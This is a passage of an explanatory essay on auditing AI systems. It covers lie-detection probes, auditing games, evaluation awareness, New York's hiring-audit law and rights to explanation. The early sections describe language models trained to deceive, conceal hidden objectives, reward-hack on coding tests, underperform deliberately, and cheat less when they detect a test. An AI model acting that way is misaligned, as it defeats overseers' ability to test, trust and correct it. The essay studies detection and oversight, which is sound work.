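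The third task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A user asked whether a statement was true, and separate instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

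| Average AUROC for detecting lies | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one given no hidden layers and 30 times as many transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text.

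The comparison may overstate the value of access to hidden layers, because the probe received the text only as compressed word counts. An auditor who read the replies and checked the facts might have done better without access to internals. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods could achieve more with the same resources.

The detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions or claiming the opposite of an established self-description. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance. Adding more training transcripts slightly worsened performance on new lies, on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model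 lies for other reasons. The X-ray networks that recognised the hospital instead of the disease had the same weakness. An overseer who relies on a lie detector therefore needs to know which kinds of lies it was tested on.

### The search for a hidden objective

The probes in these experiments had a defined target, but an auditor often doesn't know what might be wrong with a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues studied this harder problem with an auditing game. They gave a language model the objective of getting high scores from the process that grades its answers, even when those scores don't reflect good work, which is a form of reward hacking. They then trained the model to conceal this objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was.

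Three teams found it, using methods that included analysing the model's internal features, trying unusual prompts and searching the training data. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. The game supports Casper and colleagues' claim that query access is not enough, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the training data came with them. Only one team had black-box access, and it might have failed for other reasons. In another game from the same year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

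In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

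| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many generated prompts for the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many generated openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

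The three best tools did not use the model's internals. They worked because a second AI model wrote many varied prompts, which the agent rarely did by itself. One technique, introduced by Marks and colleagues, asks a model to write the user's side of a conversation. This exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work there, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

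White-box tools helped on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered the rate by about four percentage points. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activations into thousands of features that researchers try to match with human concepts. With it, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone, but it detected the same bias in 15 of 16 using generated texts.

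Sometimes a white-box tool supplied the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty tool, by contrast, made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such tools.

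These results are a reason not to assume that access to internals will improve an audit. They don't show that black-box access is enough, since even the best tool failed in 42% of runs. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. To use the black-box tools, the auditor also had to be able to submit raw text or write the start of the model's reply, which a normal chat window doesn't allow. Real faults may be harder to find than the behaviours tested, because the researchers implanted those behaviours with narrow training, which tends to leave recognisable traces inside a model.

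### Models that can tell a test from real use

Behavioural tests are evidence about real use only if a system behaves the same way in both. A conventional scoring formula does, but a language model processes much more information about its situation and may respond to signs that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it detects a test, 300 trials without a failure show a failure rate below 1% only for situations that look like tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model for misalignment because the model's output too often mentioned that it was being tested.

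In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. These results show how well models can recognise tests when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

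Conventional tests are often easy to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified its own transcripts as tests or real conversations. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

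A test that a model recognises can still be informative if recognising it doesn't change the model's behaviour. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did make a significant difference, and the results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

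Other models have reacted simply to being told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers only one task, but it suggests that a developer can't assume a new model will react to tests as the previous one did. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages about being tested and decreased when they inserted such passages.

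Developers often check whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the count in safety tests with the count in real use, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Access to the model's internals can help detect such cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that simple probes could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of all six open models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each. The probes might be detecting differences in format, so their success doesn't prove that a model treats the situation as a test.

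Anthropic tries to establish whether recognising a test affected what a model did. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model then scores whether signs of test awareness in the activations connect to a particular choice. The judge found such a connection in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers know that many of the audit results may be distorted but can't correct for it.

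Experiments on the model's activations can provide part of the answer. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the activity associated with test awareness and found that safety-related behaviour changed. This works like a paired test, except that the researchers change something inside the model. With black-box access, an auditor can make a test more realistic or tell the model that the situation is real, but cannot directly control the model's test awareness.

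Better data can solve part of the same problem. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write its own. In these simulations, signs of test awareness appeared at rates within 2.6 times those in real use. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half after release, the simulations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

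The simulation also made some large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. A million simulated conversations would also probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million. The method works best with recent private conversations, which only the developer has. Estimates based on a public collection from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own data. For this purpose, an outside auditor might gain more from the developer's conversation records than from the model's weights.

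### Information a model has but may not use

White-box access can also reveal information inside a model that doesn't reach its output. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 400 medical cases. Doctors judged that 144 of the cases involved a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, identified 65 of these hazards (45.1%), but a simple probe trained on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues describe the difference as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

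That figure is not the share of hazards that the model recognised but failed to report. An AUROC is not a detection rate, so subtracting 45.1% from it has no clear meaning. The software that searched the model's replies for keywords also missed some warnings, and an improved version of it raised the model's measured detection rate to 72.9%.

The mix of cases may have helped the probe as well. Doctors wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 of the hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients, with only 12 hazards among them. A probe that could tell the two sources apart, and had no medical information at all, would score:

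(132 × 188 + ½ × (132 × 68 + 12 × 188)) / (144 × 256) = 0.83

The true gap is therefore probably much smaller than 53 points, though the improved keyword search didn't eliminate it.

Basu and colleagues' attempts to correct the model are more informative than the headline figure. Their most successful method, adding a pattern associated with correct detections to the model's activations, corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but caused the model to miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. A sparse autoencoder identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but holding the top 20 at the levels typical of correct detections changed no decisions. In Steerling-8B, a second model designed around readable medical concepts, adjusting the relevant concepts corrected 17 of 85 errors and created 25 new ones, no better than random adjustments.

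Both models are small, and the researchers had to train their own sparse autoencoder on just 400 cases, so better tools might achieve more. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites the 53-point gap to argue that interpretability should not be the decisive condition for deployment, but the failed corrections support that view more strongly than the gap does.

The study also illustrates why a probe alone can't establish a model's reasons. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model used it. Suppose an auditor trains a probe that can recover applicants' race from a hiring model's activations. The model may have picked up race from other details without relying on it to make decisions. To find out, the auditor has to alter that information inside the model and see whether its decisions change.

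Even then, the result can be hard to interpret. If decisions change, the alteration may have disturbed other information, so the auditor should compare it with random alterations of the same size. If decisions don't change, the model may still use race, because it may hold the same information in more than one place. Basu and colleagues suggest this may be why the sparse autoencoder had no effect, since later layers could have made up for the change in one layer. Interpretability can provide evidence about why a model makes its decisions, but failing to find a forbidden reason is weak evidence that there is none.

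Researchers who build these tools are cautious about what they can do. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of white-box tools "too long and noisy" for their agent to use directly, so they filtered it in several stages. They add that checking a hypothesis about a model is easier than thinking of the right one, and a list of active features doesn't remove that difficulty. Li and colleagues want white-box methods to supplement their own, because such methods can look for test awareness without asking the model. But outside researchers can't apply them to the leading closed models, because the developers keep the weights private.

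Basu and colleagues propose a more modest use, in which a probe runs alongside the model and sends cases to a person when it detects a hazard the model has not reported. This could be useful even if nobody can explain how the model reaches its answers. But the probe would be another classifier, so the deployer would have to measure its error rates too, and measure them again whenever the model changed.

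## What does checking the institution establish, and how well has it worked?

An auditor has to examine the institution, including its decisions, records, staff and procedures, to learn whether anyone keeps measuring a model's error rates and acts when they get worse. She can't learn this from the model's weights.

### What an overseer can examine

For the hypothetical benefit-fraud screen, institutional oversight might cover six matters:

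| Matter | Questions for the agency | What good evidence can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of goal | What did developers train the model to predict, and why? | Whether the prediction suits the decision |
| Validation | Who tested the screen, on which claims, and against what alternative? | How well it worked before use, on claims like those tested |
| Monitoring | Does anyone check a random sample of the claims it passes? | Whether its performance has changed |
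| Named responsibility | Who approved the cut-off? | Who has to explain and correct a failure |
| Appeals | How many claimants appeal, how long do they wait, and how many win? | Whether the agency corrects the mistakes people report |
| Power to withdraw | What result would make the agency switch the screen off, and who decides? | Whether bad results have consequences |

Documents alone may establish little. A monitoring plan records what an agency intended to do, so an overseer also needs the results and any changes the agency made because of them. A small number of appeals may mean that the agency makes few mistakes, or that claimants don't know they can appeal.

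Institutional checks can still expose faults that tests of a model miss. For example, an overseer who asked what the developers of the American health care software had trained it to predict could have questioned the use of cost as a measure of need.

None of the six checks shows why the screen flagged a particular claim. Suppose the agency replaces its model with one that has the same error rates but uses different features. The goal, the responsible official, the appeals process, the rules for withdrawal and the figures in the validation report could all stay the same, even though the reasons for the flags would be different.

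### Why a human reviewer is not enough

Many governments rely on a person to check each output before it affects anyone. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that take this approach. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

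Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output unthinkingly. Officials who have real discretion often use it badly. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, and American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Policies on meaningful oversight call for reviewers to understand the system and consider all relevant information. But explanations have done little to help, and training reduces over-reliance on automated advice without eliminating it. Agencies also often rely on their staff to catch the mistakes of a system they adopted because it predicts better than those staff do.

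The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis saw his COMPAS score. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough for that purpose. Judicial discretion can't settle whether the score is good enough.

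Relying on reviewers can also protect the people who chose the system from blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers who followed the match.

Green therefore wants the main check to happen before an agency adopts a system. The agency would have to justify its plan in writing. He would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how well the system has done in rigorous, open tests. A well-tested system could largely automate a decision that follows fixed rules, while an untrustworthy one should play no part in a decision that depends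 heavily on judgement. In cases between these, people should keep making the decision unless experiments show that the system helps them. Researchers would run these experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring those officials, for example by checking whether they override the system more often for one racial group.

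The plan would then need democratic approval. For cities, Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. State and federal agencies could invite public comments and respond to them, as American agencies already do when they write regulations.

The main weakness of this proposal is that Green demands more evidence for human review than he offers for public review. He mentions cities that banned facial recognition after local campaigns, but gives little evidence that councils or public comments can identify a faulty system from an agency's report. Councillors may defer to the report much as officials defer to a score, and Green himself calls robust public participation "an open challenge". Not all the evidence counts against human reviewers, since one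 evaluation found that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the child welfare tool's errors. But Green's proposal can accommodate that finding, because an agency could present such evidence. The strongest part of the proposal is his demand for experiments before adoption, because agencies can then learn in a laboratory, rather than after a system has affected thousands of people, whether reviewers can catch its errors.

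### Errors as clues to a deployer's interests

An agency's written justification may not reveal its real priorities. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, look for those priorities in the system's errors. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to act for others has different interests from theirs. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, but may lose little by refusing someone who would have repaid, so it may tolerate too many wrongful refusals. Automation doesn't remove such interests, because people still choose the data, the goal and the cut-off. Amazon's CV-screening software put women at a disadvantage, probably because the company had trained it on its own biased hiring records.

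Cofone and Strandburg call the pattern of a system's mistakes its error profile. It records how often the system wrongly harms people and how often it wrongly benefits them, both overall and within each group. They draw different conclusions from different profiles:

- If a system makes few errors of either kind in any group, there is little reason to suspect the deployer.
- If it makes many errors of both kinds, the deployer has probably invested too little in it, unless a rough selection is enough, for example before a fuller review.
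- If it makes a moderate number of errors, mostly of one kind, the deployer should explain why. Criminal courts have good reason to acquit some guilty people in order to avoid convicting innocent ones. An agency that often denies food aid to families who need it, but rarely gives it to families who don't, would find its pattern harder to defend.
- If it makes more errors, or more harmful ones, about a disadvantaged group, the deployer may be neglecting people who have little power to complain.

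A suspicious profile would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of disclosure, so the deployer would have to reveal more unless it could justify the pattern. The public would always receive the overall and per-group error rates, but the deployer might show the code only to regulators.

Under this proposal, DWP might be able to keep the features used in its advances model secret, but not the model's error rates, because knowing them would do very little to help a fraudster avoid detection. Cofone and Strandburg are also suspicious of inconsistent arguments for secrecy. If an agency tolerates a screen that misses a lot of fraud, its claim that disclosure would help fraudsters is less convincing.

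The biggest problem with this approach is that error patterns also depend on how common the predicted outcome is. Cofone and Strandburg expect random errors to produce a symmetric profile. But if a fraud screen randomly misclassified 5% of claims, it would wrongly flag 490 of 9,800 honest claims and miss 10 of 200 fraudulent ones. Both error rates would be 5%, but the screen would flag 49 honest claims for every fraud it missed. An overseer who compared error counts rather than rates could wrongly conclude that the agency cared little about honest claimants.

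Comparing rates solves this problem within one group, but not between groups with different base rates, as the COMPAS dispute showed. Cofone and Strandburg also go too far in saying that it is reasonable to consider a system unbiased if its error profiles are equal, since using a separate threshold for each race can produce equal error profiles.

The deployer may also control the record of correct answers. DWP, for example, relies on its own officials' refusals. Cofone and Strandburg accept that the right decision is rarely known and that an asymmetric profile is "not conclusive". An unusual profile is a good reason to make a deployer explain itself, but it is weak evidence of the deployer's motives.

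### Six conditions, with the weakest deciding

Konrad and colleagues oppose making interpretability the decisive condition for deployment and propose six other conditions. They would apply these to each use of a model rather than to the model in general, because a model that does one task well may do a similar one badly. In an experiment they cite, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly.

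The six conditions are:

- Domain coverage: most actual use falls within the purpose for which the system is authorised.
- Verifier strength: someone can check the outputs, whether by formal proof, observation or institutional review.
- Monitoring maturity: a statistically valid plan exists for detecting failures after release.
- Accountability clarity: the records name a person or organisation responsible for the deployment.
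- Contestability: people affected can obtain reasons and appeal, and the deployer records how long appeals take and how they end.
- Revocation readiness: the deployer has decided in advance what would make it restrict or withdraw the system, and who would do so.

Each condition scores 1 if the deployer meets and documents it, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

overall score = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

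A deployer therefore can't make up for a missing appeals process with high accuracy. An average would hide the gap, since meeting five of the six conditions would still score 83%. An institution may consider a system that meets all six, but isn't obliged to use it.

Konrad and colleagues illustrate the conditions by rating existing regulation as high, medium or low. They rate American regulation of medical AI high for domain coverage, verifier strength and accountability, medium for contestability and revocation, and low for monitoring. The low rating rests on a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues of documents for 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 62 of the devices (9.0%) had documents that included a prospective study for post-market surveillance, meaning a study planned in advance to follow the device's performance after it went on sale. Companies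 may have monitored some of the other 630 devices without the documents mentioning it, but a regulator can't rely on unrecorded monitoring.

Konrad and colleagues say that medicine's lack of surveillance would block authorisation under their rule, though an individual manufacturer could correct this by adding a proper monitoring plan. However, they don't explain how to convert ratings of high, medium and low into scores of 1 and 0. All five areas they rate (medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice) have at least one low rating, so they all fail with an overall score of 0 if low counts as 0, and all pass if it counts as 1. Either way, medical devices, with one low rating, get the same overall score as criminal risk scores, with four, so the six separate ratings are more informative.

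A more basic objection is that the rule leaves out what happens when an institution goes without the system. Suppose a tool finds more cancers than a hospital's doctors do, but the hospital has no adequate monitoring plan. The rule would keep the tool out of use, regardless of whether anyone monitors the doctors or how many cancers they will miss in the meantime. The rule is easier to defend where compliance takes little effort, as with naming a responsible person, than where it requires a long study.

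If nobody can adequately verify a system's outputs, Konrad and colleagues would still let an institution use it to support decisions by a named, accountable person. This is a weak safeguard, given Green's evidence that the person may be unable to tell when the system is wrong.

### What New York's hiring audits measure

New York City has tried one kind of institutional check. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates of the tool's use.

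The audit reports how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, and of each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then calculates impact ratios from these figures. The law does not require evidence of validity, meaning that the people the tool favours are better at the job.

Using the median is also a problem because employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio for women is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, 60 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 12% and 8%, and the ratio is 0.67.

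The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. This took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central list and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio fell below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule.

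That result may be consistent with an earlier study of 13 audit reports, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The 96% is a share of ratios, not audits, and each audit contains many ratios. If an audit reported 18 ratios, and each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, there would be a 52% chance that at least one was.

Missing data make even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a known number of applicants, and x other applicants are of unknown race, then:

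selected / (known + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (known + x)

For example, suppose a tool selects 45% of 100 Black applicants and 50% of the group with the highest selection rate, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.9. Another 50 applicants haven't stated their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool selected them instead, the rate would be 95/150, or about 63%, and the ratio would rise to 1.27.

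Under this extreme assumption, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%. The second figure is more realistic, but people who decline to state their race may differ from people who state it.

Some audits had little connection with the employer that published them. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from that employer. Auditors may use test data if there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one audit, the test data included scores from a random number generator, and those scores couldn't be used to measure how the tool treated applicants.

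Even so, some companies used the audits to make broad claims. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find how many people in each group the audit covered.

### Employers that publish nothing

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 (5%) and notices to job applicants from 13 (3%). Many of the others may have broken the law, but an outsider can't tell how many.

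The difficulty comes from how the law defines a covered tool. The law applies if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same software but have different legal duties because they weight its scores differently. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have concluded that its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law. The study calls this "null compliance" because it's impossible to tell from the evidence whether the employer has complied.

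Employers also have reasons to keep an audit private. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, so one violation that lasted a year would cost at most $547,500. A published audit with low impact ratios could help applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer far more. Employers with poor results may therefore be less likely to publish, in which case the published audits would make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

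The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but job applicants rarely know enough to complain. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department responsible. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he judged its enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one.

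The 17 instances are not proven violations, and one company could account for several. Still, the large difference suggests that the department could have found more problems under the existing rules. Better reviews won't solve everything, though. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

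DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. The city has a similar weakness in overseeing its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes another state audit, from September 2026, which noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That is progress in reporting, but it doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

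### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or in the outcome of the audit. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions. Gerchick and colleagues warn that companies may go "opinion shopping", trying different auditors until one gives a favourable result. They found that one auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. This doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, since its clients could have withheld audits that their tools failed.

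Audited companies can also limit what auditors see. Local Law 144 places duties on employers, but most employers lease their tools from vendors, who hold the training data and the model. Auditors have told researchers that they struggled to get the data they needed. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws give auditors more access, require employers to register an audit before they use a tool, and make the regulator publish every audit in one place. With compulsory registration, an employer could no longer hide an unfavourable audit by leaving it off its website, though it could still switch auditors before the audit was finished. Gerchick and colleagues also mention licensing auditors and rewarding those who discover bias, but don't work out either idea in detail.

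The same problems arise with frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed that outside auditors verify these companies' claims about safety and security. The auditors would have secure access to confidential information and examine the companies' practices as well as their models. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would help readers tell a short test through a public interface from a thorough investigation.

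An audit of a developer can't establish that its customers use the model responsibly. Konrad and colleagues therefore argue that each organisation that builds a general-purpose model into hiring, medical care or another consequential process should have to meet the six conditions for that use. New York's law has the opposite gap, because it binds employers that use hiring tools but not the vendors that build them.

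Konrad and colleagues also want several kinds of evaluator to assess each deployment, including technical specialists, experts in the field and people affected by the decisions. The evaluators would agree on the criteria in advance, publish their methods except where secrecy is necessary, and report disagreements instead of averaging their judgments. If one evaluator found a serious fault, the others couldn't remove that finding from the report. This would make opinion shopping harder, but Konrad and colleagues don't say who would choose and pay the evaluators. A company that selected all of them could still avoid those most likely to object.

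## Are people owed reasons even from an accurate system?

Suppose independent evaluators confirm that a lender's model is accurate and properly monitored. The model rejects a woman's loan application, and she asks why. The lender can tell her how often the model is right and how to appeal, but not what in her application counted against her. Some philosophers argue that this answer wrongs her, or wrongs the public, even if the model was right about her. Some legal rules mainly concern results, while others entitle her to reasons.

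### Explanations as a means of acting for oneself

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for rating schoolteachers, and used its scores to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the dismissals. One teacher, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) uses such cases to argue that people have a moral right to explanations.

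On this account, a right is a limit on what decision-makers may do. To establish one, Vredenburgh has to show that it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, that nothing else would protect that interest as well, and that nobody affected could reasonably reject the cost. She calls the interest informed self-advocacy, which covers three abilities:

- Representation is the ability to influence what the rules will be.
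- Agency is the ability to plan ahead and meet the rules, for example by gaining the qualifications for a job.
- Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected.

These abilities matter most in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare agencies. An accuracy figure does little to give people these abilities. If the loan applicant learns that the model is right 95% of the time, she still doesn't know what to change before she applies again, or whether her case is among the 5% it gets wrong.

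Evidence that something went wrong may not be enough for people to contest a decision. Few job applicants will recognise that the use of a test or a credit score is open to challenge unless the employer says why it considers it relevant to the job. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified. All the applications included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father.

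She asks only that decision-makers tell people the relevant rule, the main reasons for having it, and what generally leads to the outcome it is meant to secure, such as loan repayment. They don't have to reconstruct how they reached each decision. The Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme, for instance, calculated benefit debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year, much as Michigan's agency spread earnings over a quarter. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with irregular work could see why their debt notices were wrong without learning anything more about their own cases.

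Many people could not use even a clear rule without help, so Vredenburgh also calls for free access to experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, claimants received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing.

A deployer could meet most of these demands without knowing why its model produced a particular output. If the model is too complex for anyone to state its rules, Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler copy and checking that its outputs match the original's. This is the weakest step in her argument, because she accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, and a copy that agreed with the original on 95% of applications would give a false account of at least the other 5%.

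She would prohibit opaque systems that distribute harms or entitlements when the stakes are high and people have no chance to learn how to comply. For systems that distribute benefits such as jobs, she would accept more abstract explanations, as long as they leave all competitors equally well informed.

### Power that the public can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues from what a political community is owed. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. COMPAS gave its vendor power of this kind, since one instruction from the chief executive to the engineers could affect bail decisions in dozens of places. The argument has three steps:

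1. Power over others is in tension with freedom and equality, even when its holders use it well. It is therefore normally permissible only if they follow proper procedures (legitimacy) and have the right to exercise it (authority).
2. Legitimacy and authority require publicity, which means that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the holders of power meet both conditions.
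3. Citizens cannot find this out unless the powerful can explain how they make decisions.

Lazar's argument depends mostly on its second step, which he defends by imagining a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret computer system that keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. The town did appoint her, but neither she nor anyone else can prove it, and Lazar argues that her order therefore gives you no reason to obey. Similarly, he holds that people who can't tell whether officials are treating them as equals do not have an equal relationship with those officials.

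The duty Lazar describes is owed chiefly to the community, so a deployer can often meet it by explaining the whole system instead of each decision. If a public explanation would defeat the system's purpose, as with military systems, the deployer can explain the system to elected representatives in private.

Audits and institutional oversight already cover much of what he wants explained, and they don't require anyone to follow the model's computation. A deployer can say which rules it meant to apply, what data it used and who authorised the system. Paired tests can show whether the system treats like cases alike, and retraining can show whether a slightly different model would have reached other decisions.

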